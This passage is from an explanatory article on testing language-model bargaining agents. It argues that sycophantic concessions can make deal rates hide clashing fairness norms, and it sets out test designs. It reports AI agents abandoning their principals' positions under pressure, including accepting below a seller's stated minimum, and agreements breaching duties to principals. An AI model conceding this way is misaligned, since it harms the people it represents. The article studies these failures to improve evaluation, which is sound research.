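# How sycophantic concessions hide disagreement about fairness in tests of language-model bargaining

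## What the problem is: agreement in a test without agreement about fairness

Computer scientists have long studied software that negotiates for people. The newest such programs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some are already in use. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists a service that phones companies to dispute its customers' bills and another that runs outbound sales for sales staff. A developer can test a model for such work by having two models bargain many times and counting the deals. For instance, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) defines the negotiation success rate as the share of trials that reach agreement before a limit on turns or time.

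A high agreement rate may mean that one model tends to go along with whatever the other proposes, rather than that the two can settle their differences. In that case, they may still apply incompatible rules about what a fair division is, and the conflict can return as deadlock once each model acts for a client who expects it to stand firm.

### Basic terms of bargaining

An agent bargains on behalf of its *principal*, a person or organisation. The *counterparty* is the other side, which may be a person or another agent. Each side has a *reservation value*, the worst terms it would accept. If a seller will take no less than 12,000 for a car and a buyer will pay no more than 14,000, any price between those figures suits both better than no sale. This range is the *zone of possible agreement*. In *TERMS-Bench*, a test of 13 models by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the zone exists when the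 buyer's reservation value is at least as high as the seller's, and its width is the gap between the two.

An *impasse* is a negotiation that ends without agreement even though a deal would have left both sides better off. When the buyer's maximum price is below the seller's minimum, no such deal exists, so walking away is the correct result, and Zhang and colleagues score any deal as a mistake.

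A *bargaining problem* is a situation in which several agreements would benefit both sides, but the sides have opposed preferences over them. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines it formally as a game with more than one equilibrium, an outcome that neither player can improve for itself by changing course alone. Each of these equilibria is Pareto-optimal (no alternative helps one player without hurting the other), and the principals rank them differently. Two drivers choosing which side of the road to use do not face a bargaining problem, because either agreement suits both equally well.

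People often resolve bargaining problems with a *fairness norm*, a rule for choosing among mutually beneficial divisions, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to contribution. Stastny and colleagues write these rules as welfare functions, which are formulas that score each outcome. But two parties may hold different norms that recommend different divisions, which is called *normative disagreement*.

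### Two firms and a surplus of 100

Suppose firms A and B finish a joint project that leaves a surplus of 100 to divide, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Both firms accept that A did 70% of the work. A language model bargains for each firm. A's agent applies the norm that shares should follow contribution, so it asks for 70. B's agent applies the norm of equal shares, so it asks for 50. Any split that leaves both firms with something lies inside the zone of possible agreement, but the two demands add up to 120. More facts about the project would not close the gap, because the agents already agree about the facts.

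In one conversation, B's agent first proposes an equal split. A's agent replies, "We think 70/30 is the right division here." It gives no new reason and offers nothing in exchange. B's agent answers, "That sounds reasonable, let's go with 70/30," and the talks end in a deal.

Now suppose firm B has instructed its agent to hold out for equal shares. The opening and the reply from A's agent are the same, but B's agent then writes, "Our position is 50/50, and we can't sign for less." Each agent repeats its figure until the rounds run out. Both firms get nothing, although 60/40 or either of the proposed splits would have been better for each of them.

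An evaluator who ran only the first conversation would report a success, even though the same norms clashed in both conversations. In the first, the clash was a *latent conflict*, meaning a normative disagreement between two agents that does not show in the recorded outcome because one of them gave way.

An agent that yields can serve its principal better than one that doesn't. Firm B received 30 when its agent yielded and nothing when its agent held firm. But the concession makes the deal a poor basis for predicting later bargaining. An evaluator who takes the deal as evidence that these two agents can settle disputes about fairness is relying on B's agent to keep yielding. Firm B has an obvious reason to stop its agent from yielding, because the firm got 20 less than its agent's own norm prescribes.

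### Where agreeable behaviour comes from

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to defer to whoever it is talking to for reasons unrelated to the merits. It can lead to *capitulation*, the act of giving up the principal's position under social pressure, without a new argument, new information or anything in return. Li and Shi illustrate capitulation with a used-car sale. The owner asks 15,000 and has named 12,000 as her minimum. A buyer offers 11,500 in cash and says he has other cars to see that afternoon. The owner's agent accepts on the spot.

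In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that a model ought to agree when the other person is right. They call agreement sycophantic only when the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. An answer key can separate the two kinds of agreement in a factual quiz, but no such key exists for a dispute over whether a 70/30 or a 50/50 split is fair. Sycophancy is therefore harder to establish in bargaining than in the studies that first documented it.

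The usual explanation for this tendency is how developers train chatbots. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer trains it further on example conversations that show how an assistant should answer. Many developers then add *preference training*. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The stages after pretraining produce an *assistant-tuned model*. If the people comparing answers even slightly favor those that agree with them, the reward model learns to favor those answers too.

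Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. All five assistants they tested deferred to users. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 human comparisons of answers. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also rewarded truthfulness.

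Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training turns such a lean into behaviour. In their analysis, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When training pressure is light, agreement becomes more common on a question if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones, and less common if they earn less. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of questions in which the user states a false belief, then scored the answers with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The effect is small if the model was already sure of its own answer before preference training. It could therefore be larger on questions of fairness, where a model may well be unsure, than on questions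 of fact.

Researchers now dispute how much preference training is to blame for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three large sets of human comparisons, and much of it appeared where agreement was appropriate. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy after each training stage of three openly documented models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons. However, some of the fine-tuning conversations came from commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training, so an indirect influence remains possible.

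*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for bargaining because it separates two behaviours that earlier work had treated as one. The first, leaning toward a claim already in the question, occurs even in models that have had only pretraining. The second, dropping one's own stated answer when the other speaker objects, is largely absent from those models but appears in every model with later training, from supervised fine-tuning onward. The finished assistants gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers when the other speaker objected without naming an alternative. When the objection named a different answer, assistant-tuned models switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right. A counter-offer resembles this second kind of objection. However, the study used multiple-choice questions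 and mainly tested models of seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and the models were not acting on anyone's behalf.

In most of this research the model defers to its user, but in a negotiation it is speaking to a counterparty. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) trained a model on conversations in which the human speaker was labeled "John" instead of "user". The model was about as sycophantic toward speakers whose names had never appeared in that training. It thus seems to be sycophantic toward whoever it is addressing, which is a reason to expect the same toward a counterparty, though Sun and colleagues did not test bargaining.

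### Four links from an easy deal to a later deadlock

The claim that sycophantic concessions hide disagreement about fairness is a chain with four links:

1. The two models apply different fairness norms, and in the case at hand the norms recommend different divisions.
2. One model gives way for reasons unrelated to the merits.
3. The evaluator's measure counts the result as agreement.
4. *Firm representation*, meaning deployment in which someone prompts, trains or supervises the agent to hold its principal's position, brings the conflict back as impasse.

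Each link needs its own evidence, because one can hold while another fails. Two very sycophantic models may share a fairness norm, in which case their easy concessions hide no disagreement. A model may also keep conceding after deployment, in which case the party it represents gets poor terms and the deadlock never occurs.

So far, the case that separately built agents could end up with different norms rests mainly on how companies work. Stastny and colleagues imagine two companies that each train a negotiating system and deploy it without consulting the other. Each company picks a norm it can reasonably defend, and nothing ensures that they pick the same one. In small simulated games, simple learning programs with incompatible norms failed to cooperate. The argument and the simulations make the danger credible, but they don't show how often two current language models disagree about a fair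 split.

The claim that sycophancy leads to concessions in bargaining also rests partly on argument. Li and Shi reason that an agent that defers to the current speaker must abandon its principal's position when it represents one. Albayaydh and Zhao more cautiously name sycophancy as a candidate explanation for premature concessions, distinct from failures of reasoning. Direct evidence of deference between agents comes from debates about facts. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between agents as putting harmony above the assigned goal. They had two models debate without a judge. Of the disputes in which at least one model began with the right answer, 55 to 86% did not end in agreement on that answer, depending on the models and the question set. This figure includes debates that stayed unresolved, so it overstates how often a model gave in.

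There is much firmer evidence that counting deals leaves out a lot. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models close nearly every possible deal but differ in how much of the surplus they secure. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of people and groups of language models achieved similar total gains, but the models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people conceded less and were refused more often. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had 17 models negotiate for a simulated principal and checked every agreement against duties taken from agency law, such as staying within the principal's limit and keeping the principal's secrets. Of the agreements reached, 48% breached at least one duty. Deal rates still ranked the models in much the same order as Liu's stricter measure did, so they are of some use for comparing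 models, but they could not show whether a particular agreement was sound. Fairness was not among the duties, so the 48% cannot be used to estimate latent conflict.

Some evidence suggests that changing a model's instructions can stop it from closing deals, as would happen if firm representation brought the conflict back. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o with a disagreeable persona still moved off its opening offer in 90% of runs, close to its usual 95%, but accepted an offer in only 1%. However, a disagreeable persona would lower acceptance whether or not the agents' fairness norms clashed, so attributing a deadlock to such a clash requires a test in which the evaluator knows both agents' norms beforehand.

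## Choosing a scenario in which fairness norms can conflict

Two agents with opposite views of fairness will behave alike whenever their norms recommend the same outcome. To test whether norms clash, an evaluator therefore needs a scenario in which they recommend different outcomes. Many of the games researchers use to test language models do not meet this condition.

### Why popular test games cannot reveal normative disagreement

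*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, discusses strategic behaviour through two classic games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. Players may be tempted to defect, but nobody disputes which outcome counts as cooperation. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the social dilemmas researchers usually study have a single, clear cooperative outcome. When agents fail to cooperate in such a game, the cause may be greed or mistrust, but not disagreement about what is fair.

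In Bach or Stravinsky, also known as Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Affonso's version pays (10, 7) if both pick the first option and (7, 10) if both pick the second, with player 1's payoff first. If they pick different options, both get nothing. This is a bargaining problem because the players rank the two agreements differently. But it is also a *symmetric* game, which Stastny and colleagues define as one where, for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b), the reversed pair (b, a) is also attainable.

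Symmetry matters because most people expect a fairness norm to be *impartial*, meaning that its verdict doesn't depend on which player has which number. An impartial norm therefore scores (10, 7) and (7, 10) equally. If both players can see a fair coin flip and let it decide, each can expect 8.5 points, and Stastny and colleagues argue that every impartial norm then recommends the coin. (A norm based only on total points rates the coin and the two plain agreements equally, so it gives no reason to object to the coin.) Agents with different norms can agree in this game without either giving way. If they fail to agree, the evaluator learns that they coordinate badly but nothing about their norms.

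The same goes for most games about dividing a fixed sum. In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously name a share of 100 tokens. Both get what they asked for if the demands total 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. The game is symmetric, so equal shares are the obvious answer. Affonso found that when models played each other, their demands clustered between 32 and 51% of the total, so most pairs of demands would be compatible. That could reflect a shared norm of equal shares, caution or deference, and these explanations can't be separated using this game.

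An evaluator also can't rely on how a paper describes its game. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) calls the (10, 7) and (7, 10) payoffs asymmetric because the players prefer different options, but the payoffs are symmetric in the sense that matters for norms.

Fairness norms can also agree when agents have different preferences. Albayaydh and Zhao specify a trade in which two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Agent 1 gets 2 points for each unit of A and 1 point for each unit of B, and agent 2 has the opposite values. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, both get 200 points. If they split each good equally, both get 150. The outcome of 200 each has the highest total, is best for the worse-off agent and is equal, so the usual norms all recommend it. An agent that splits both goods equally here has therefore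 made a mistake rather than revealed a view about fairness.

### How norms come apart in an asymmetric game

Write V₁ and V₂ for the two players' payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ for what each gets if there is no deal. Three common welfare functions are then:

- Utilitarian welfare is the total payoff, V₁ + V₂.
- Egalitarian welfare is the smaller of the two gains, min(V₁ − d₁, V₂ − d₂).
- Nash welfare is the product of the two gains, (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂).

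Each norm recommends the outcome with the highest score. A fourth norm, the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, recommends the efficient outcome that gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain from any deal.

Stastny and colleagues use an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky to show how these norms can diverge. The players get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. They can also toss a fair coin to choose between B and S, which gives them (3, 1.5) on average.

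| Norm | Both choose B: (4, 1) | Both choose S: (2, 2) | Fair coin: (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (total) | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian (smaller gain) | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash (product of gains) | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

B is best under the utilitarian norm, S under the egalitarian norm, and the coin toss under the Nash norm. No biased coin would raise the Nash score above 4.5. Each choice rests on a respectable principle, so two agents could reasonably hold out for different outcomes. If the rules of the test don't allow a coin toss or another outcome between B and S, the two have the same Nash score, so neither is better under that norm.

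This game cannot separate the Nash norm from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because both recommend the coin. Player 1 can gain at most 4 and player 2 at most 2, and the coin gives each of them three-quarters of their maximum. Yet Baumann warns that one side may consider the Nash solution fair while the other uses Kalai-Smorodinsky, even when both know all the payoffs. Limiting how much one side can use is enough to make the two solutions differ. Suppose two laboratories share 100 hours on a machine and value each hour equally, but the second has work for only 50 hours. The Nash norm recommends 50 hours each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution recommends about 67 for the first and 33 for the second, because the first can use twice as many hours.

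Asymmetry alone doesn't guarantee a dispute about fairness. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two possible agreements, whose payoffs are (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 would prefer the second, but it has a lower total, is less equal and leaves the worse-off player with much less, so no impartial norm would recommend it. A player who insists on 11 is being selfish, and an evaluator should not record the resulting deadlock as normative disagreement.

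The units also matter. Doubling player 2's points in the asymmetric game turns (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (4, 2) and (2, 4), which makes the game symmetric. This rescaling doesn't affect the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky recommendations, but it does affect the utilitarian and egalitarian ones, because they compare one player's points with the other's. The conflict in the table is therefore real only if a point is worth the same to both sides. The simplest way to meet this condition is to state both payoffs in money, although a dollar may still matter more to one principal than to the other.

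Unequal contributions can make two fairness norms conflict even when the payoffs are symmetric. In the dispute between firms A and B over 70/30 and 50/50, every split of the 100 has a mirror image, so the welfare functions above give neither firm a reason to ask for more than half. The argument for 70 is based on who did the work, which the payoffs don't include. *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2005) studied how such claims affect people's bargaining when there is no longer enough money to satisfy them. The claims influenced opening offers, concessions, how long people bargained and whether they reached agreement.

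Whichever kind of asymmetry the evaluator chooses must be large enough for the models to respond to it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini repeatedly choose how much to produce for a shared market. When one agent valued production only slightly more than the other, both still behaved as if they were identical. Above some gap that the paper doesn't quantify, the agents switched abruptly to pursuing their own profit. Agents that did not know the other's valuation assumed it matched their own. A small or undisclosed asymmetry may therefore have no effect on how models bargain.

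Asymmetry alone may not produce more deadlocks. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), agents agreed in 69.4% of 1,080 trials, and did so less often when traffic density was equal on both sides than when it was unequal. Perhaps an obvious difference gave one driver a reason to let the other go first. An asymmetric scenario allows agents to disagree about what is fair, but whether they do depends on the norms they bring.

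### What happened when learning programs held different norms

Stastny and colleagues ran their experiments with small programs that learned by trial and error, not with language models. They compared two games that have one clear form of cooperation with two asymmetric bargaining problems. The first two were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. The bargaining problems were a repeated, asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky and a modified Coin Game in which players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together. Always taking these shared coins yields the highest total but favors one player. Under a norm that also penalizes inequality, the disadvantaged player could sometimes take another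 coin alone.

Some programs learned through Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which takes into account how a player's moves will change what its opponent learns next and involves no explicit norm. The others used a form of tit-for-tat, in which a program learns to cooperate in the way that maximises a chosen welfare function and punishes the other player for departing from that behaviour. Stastny and colleagues gave some of the tit-for-tat programs the utilitarian norm and others an *inequity-averse* norm, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from the total.

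Stastny and colleagues then tested the programs in *self-play*, which paired programs that had trained together, and *cross-play*, which paired programs that had trained separately. For language models, self-play usually means that a model faces a copy of itself, and cross-play that it faces a different model. To avoid taking sides between the norms, they scored each pair by whichever norm rated its result more highly. A score of 0 meant complete failure, and 1 meant the best possible result under at least one norm.

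In the games with one form of cooperation, separately trained programs usually still cooperated. In the bargaining problems, separately trained programs that shared a norm did slightly worse than programs trained together, and those that didn't share a norm did far worse. Incompatible conventions can also arise by accident of training. LOLA programs failed in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, although nobody had given them a norm, because different training runs had settled on different agreements and programs from separate runs therefore made conflicting choices.

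Anyone designing a test should know that two agents can disagree about fairness without conflict if each one's norm favors the other side. In the modified Coin Game, the pair scored only 0.12 when the first player followed the utilitarian norm and the second the inequity-averse norm, but 0.92 when they swapped norms. Probably only the first arrangement made their demands conflict. A favored player who is willing to even things out and a disadvantaged player who cares only about the total leave room for each other. The same would happen with firms A and B if A's agent believed in equal shares and B's agent in shares by contribution. They would ask for 50 and 30, and the surplus would cover both demands.

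Stastny and colleagues also tested a remedy they call a *norm-adaptive policy*, which lets an agent follow different norms in different circumstances. Their agent began with one norm from a list of acceptable ones. If the other player seemed to be following a different norm, the agent drew a new norm at random from its list. It punished only behaviour that it classed as real defection, whereas the original tit-for-tat programs sometimes misclassified a different norm as cheating and retaliated. In the modified Coin Game, pairs with at least one adaptive player scored between 0.69 and 0.95. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two players' lists had no norm in common.

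However, an adaptive agent is easy to exploit. An agent that accepts both the utilitarian and the inequity-averse norm follows the inequity-averse norm whenever its counterpart accepts nothing else. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, a player 1 who prefers (4, 1) but accepts (2, 2) gets 2 points against a player 2 who always insists on S. That is better than getting nothing, but it gives player 2 a reason not to compromise.

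Stastny and colleagues argue that better engineering cannot remove this trade-off. Their argument concerns two agents with different norms, where each norm favors its holder and would be an equilibrium if both players followed it. When these agents meet, neither can get more than it would by adopting the other's norm. Otherwise, a player could gain by deviating when both followed that norm, so it would not be an equilibrium. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, this limits player 1 to 2 points and player 2 to 1 point. An agent flexible enough to beat the limit against many kinds of counterpart is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so some counterpart can exploit it. This suggests why a principal might prefer a firm agent despite knowing that firmness risks deadlock.

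These experiments date from 2021 and used programs far simpler than today's language models. The programs could not exchange messages, had exact information about each other's rewards, and were trained only on the game they were playing. They also had not been trained to defer to others, so their conflicts showed up directly in the scores.

### Language models with an assigned ethical framework

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) brought a similar question to language models in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*. They call an allocation problem *non-degenerate* if no single allocation is best under every norm being considered. If five people want cake and differ only in how hungry they are, every norm they discuss would give the largest piece to the hungriest person, so it makes no difference which norm an agent holds. In their non-degenerate version, one person's pleasure grows with every additional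 slice, and another gets nothing from eating cake but values being included. Maximising total pleasure would give the first person the whole cake, but protecting the worst-off person requires giving the second a piece.

Their main experiment used a hospital with eight patients and too few resources. In the standard version, the agents had 3 intensive-care beds, 2 ventilators, 3 surgical slots and limited amounts of nursing time and two medicines. Two agents debated for three rounds. In each round, both proposed a complete allocation and justified it, and at the end both submitted a final one. One agent received passages from a philosophical text that represented one of six ethical frameworks, such as Mill's *Utilitarianism* or Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. The other either had no assigned framework or was told to favor patients by race, age, gender and wealth. Chaki and colleagues ran 600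 debates using Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, covering 50 groups of patients, six frameworks and two kinds of counterpart.

An allocation's score is based on the share of each patient's needs that it meets. Each framework has its own measure for combining these shares. For example, the utilitarian measure weights each patient's share by their chance of survival and adds up the results, while the Rawlsian measure is the share of the worst-off patient. The scoring is coarse because any amount above zero counts as meeting a need, so one unit of a medicine earns as much credit as fifteen.

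Chaki and colleagues report that when the counterpart had no assigned framework, the agents typically reached nearly identical allocations by the second or third round. They argued about doses, nursing hours and feasibility, but seldom about principles. But the average scores suggest that some differences remained. When one agent followed Rawls, its final allocations met 67% of the worst-off patient's needs on average, while its counterpart's met 37%.

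Agents agreed much less when their counterpart was biased. In one debate, the biased agent initially gave four patients nothing. The egalitarian agent restored their care, and the biased agent then granted them small amounts of medicine and nursing but no surgery. By the end, both agents worked within the hospital's limits but still disagreed about who deserved treatment. In the Rawlsian debates, the biased agent's final allocations met only 6% of the worst-off patient's needs.

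This experiment is a good model for choosing a scenario but weak evidence about normative disagreement. No debate paired agents with two different ethical frameworks, so the study cannot show whether, for example, a utilitarian and an egalitarian agent would deadlock. Resisting racial bias is also a different task from settling a reasonable dispute, because racial bias is not a defensible norm. Finally, the agents had no stake in the outcome and lost nothing by failing to agree.

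Assigning a framework also did not ensure that an agent followed it. Agents with the utilitarian text scored 5.17 on the utilitarian measure, while agents whose text prioritized disadvantaged patients scored higher, at 5.54. An evaluator who assigns norms through a prompt therefore needs to check that the agent's proposals reflect them.

Agents can also avoid a conflict by allocating more than is available, as they did in one of the debates. The hospital had 45 units of a medicine. The agents soon agreed about beds, the ventilator and surgery, but they kept adding medicine for more patients without taking any away from others. Their final allocations used 50 and 53 units. Chaki and colleagues excluded such allocations from their statistical comparisons. A bargaining test should likewise reject any deal that allocates more than is available, or agents may appear to settle a dispute by granting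 both demands.

### Equal splits as a default

An equal split is hard to interpret because it may express a norm or just save effort. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) examined this in 720 four-round games between pairs of models. Two agents shared a pool of resources such as wood and stone. Each had private projects that needed particular combinations of resources and had different rewards. The agents could send up to five messages each before deciding separately what to take. If together they took more of any resource than the pool contained, both got nothing for that round. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, all of which could find the best joint allocation when working alone with full information.

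The two agents requested identical quantities of a resource in 12.5% of rounds. In nearly half of those cases, the pair earned less in total than it could have. Claude split equally most often, in 15.9% of its rounds, and GPT-5 mini least often, in 10.7%. Yao, Zou and Hawkins see the equal split as a shortcut that saves the agents from finding out what each one needs. They tested this explanation by showing GPT-5 mini and Qwen each other's projects in advance, and the share of rounds with a wasteful equal split fell from 5.0% to 1.7%. If the models had treated equal quantities as a firm principle, the extra information should have made less difference.

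People seem to handle this trade-off differently. *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) found that people avoided equal earnings when another deal would have made at least one of them better off without making the other worse off. Many pairs even chose an unequal deal with a higher total over an efficient equal one.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins judge each round by the total reward, a utilitarian standard. When the agents' goals were fully compatible, both could reach their individual best at once, so an equal split that lowered the total helped neither. When their goals conflicted strongly, the highest total could require one agent to accept less, and an agent might refuse for egalitarian reasons. However, both agents could have gained from unequal splits by taking turns as the higher earner over the four rounds. They seldom took turns. The higher earner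 changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time, and pairs alternated through all four rounds in 2.2% of cases.

The study also found that pairs of different models often did better than copies of the same model when their goals conflicted. Claude and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best possible total, compared with 63.7% for two copies of Claude and 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. This is the opposite of what Stastny and colleagues saw when they paired programs with different norms. Yao, Zou and Hawkins suggest that diverse behaviour helps coordination. Unequal deference could also explain the result, since Claude accepted 44% of the explicit proposals it received and GPT-5 mini only 21%. If one model tends to propose and the other to accept, they will collide less often, whatever their fairness norms. The game was not designed to detect this, because nobody had established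 each model's norm for a fair division beforehand.

### A checklist for a scenario

A scenario is suitable for testing normative disagreement if it meets four conditions:

1. The payoffs or the contributions are asymmetric. To check the payoffs, list every attainable pair and reverse it. If all the reversed pairs are attainable too, the asymmetry has to come from unequal work, investment or earlier claims, and both agents' instructions should state those facts.
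2. At least two defensible norms recommend different splits, and the resulting demands add up to more than is available. Work out each norm's recommendation before running the test. Then assign the norms to the two sides in both possible ways. The arrangement in which each norm favors the other side makes a useful control, since the agents hold the same two norms but their demands fit together.
3. Both agents know both sides' payoffs, in a common unit such as money. Otherwise, a deadlock may come from a mistaken belief about what the other side needs, and an equal split may be no more than a guess. Real negotiators often lack this information, so a second version with private payoffs can show how far the result carries over.
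4. Failing to agree has a real cost for both sides. The simplest rule is that both get nothing, provided that every split under dispute would give each of them something. The agents should know this rule from the start, and the evaluator should enforce it even when the two final positions are close.

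## Finding out what each model thinks is fair before it bargains

An evaluator needs to learn each model's norm before the talks begin. An opening demand mixes what an agent considers fair with what it hopes to get, and after the first proposal, sycophancy can also distort what the agent says. Suppose firm B's agent reads a proposal of 70/30 before it first says what split is fair, and then says 70/30. That answer could be its norm or a concession, and an evaluator who asked the agent privately before the talks can tell which.

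The traffic experiment in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* shows how much agents' public statements can differ from their private ones. In every turn, each agent wrote a private bid and note, which its opponent never saw, and a public bid and message. The attitude of the note (for example, dismissing or acknowledging the other side's case) matched that of the message in only 44.5% of turns. The two bids were often identical even when the attitudes differed. But when an agent dismissed the other side's case in private and acknowledged it in public, its public bid was lower than its private one 39.5% of the time. Google's Gemma 3 12B, a small model, wrote and classified all of this text, so other models may behave differently. Most of the private notes also came after the agents had read each other's proposals, and ruling out that influence requires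 asking each model what it thinks is fair before the talks begin.

### How to ask

Economists have a standard way to find out what people think is fair, which is to ask a *spectator* to divide other people's money with no stake in the result. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), spectators see what two workers earned in a competition for a fixed prize and decide how much to redistribute. The experiment varies the probability that luck, rather than performance, decided the winner. An egalitarian always equalizes the earnings, a libertarian never changes them, and a meritocrat redistributes more when luck is more likely to have decided the winner. One choice is not enough to identify a spectator's norm, because the egalitarian and the meritocrat both choose equal earnings when luck alone decided the winner.

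The same approach works for language models. In the dispute between firms A and B, an evaluator can ask the model for a fair split of the 100 in four cases, where A did 50, 60, 70 and 90% of the work. A model whose standard of fairness is equal shares will give A 50 every time, while one whose standard is contribution will give A more as A's share of the work grows.

The full procedure has four steps:

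1. Start a fresh conversation, state the facts and ask the model which division is fair, as a neutral judge with nothing at stake. Ask for a number. The question should not mention any proposal or describe the model as anyone's agent.
2. Ask again from each party's seat, in separate conversations. A model that applies an impartial norm will name the same division each time. If it names a larger share for whichever firm it is sitting with, it will probably demand more in the talks than its norm prescribes.
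3. Change features that should make no difference, such as the wording, the order of the parties and the sum of money. Also change whether the model has to propose a division or choose one from a list.
4. Repeat each version 50 to 100 times, with the settings that the deployed agent will use, and keep every answer. A model that gives A 50 half the time and 70 the other half has an average of 60, which is a split it never recommended.

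These answers also provide a baseline for asking the model again after the deal.

### What models choose when told to be fair

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as neutral judges. In each prompt, they described several people and a set of indivisible objects, listed how much each person valued each object, and asked the model to allocate the objects "fairly". In the standard version, five people shared 15 objects. They generated 200 cases for each setting.

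Each allocation received two scores. The first was the total value it produced, as a percentage of the highest possible total. The second measured *envy-freeness up to one good*, which requires that nobody would prefer another person's bundle after removing one item from it. All three models did well on total value, averaging 92 to 94%. On the envy-freeness measure, GPT-4o and Claude averaged about 35% and Gemini 17%. A standard algorithm that maximises the Nash product scored 100% on the envy-freeness measure and still reached 86% of the highest total. The models therefore gave up much equality for a small gain in total value. This pattern was stronger when some people valued everything more highly than others did, because reaching the highest total then required giving those people most of the objects.

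This looks like a utilitarian norm, but it could partly be a shortcut. The models were prompted to return only an allocation, without any reasoning, and giving each object to whoever values it most is easier than checking for envy, which requires comparing whole bundles.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It gave each of four models ten allocation problems from an earlier study of people, 100 times each. In one problem, 32.6% of people chose the only allocation that made everyone equally well off. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. When the models chose from a short list of allocations instead of constructing one, GPT-4o picked the option that made everyone equally well off more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than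 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B picked it less than 2% of the time.

The same model can look indifferent to equality or strongly committed to it, depending on whether it has to work out the division itself. Splitting 100 between two firms takes little arithmetic, so the problem should be smaller there, but an evaluator should still use both formats. Given the same list of options, two models favored equality and two did not, a disagreement that the open question had mostly hidden.

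Hosseini and Khanna also tested whether a personal stake matters, by making the model one of the people who would receive goods. Having a stake did not significantly change people's answers in the original study, but it did change the models' answers. Models sometimes favored themselves and sometimes sacrificed their own share for others. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model with a stake will favor itself, and has to measure the effect for each model in each bargaining role.

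### What models accept for themselves

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied only this first-person view in *Fair Like Us?*. They told each of seven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that it was one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. Each model answered the same questions as 150 human participants, who had ten questions each, so each model gave about 1,500 answers. In some questions, the model had to say whether its share was acceptable, and in others, whether it wanted to keep its share or swap with another pirate.

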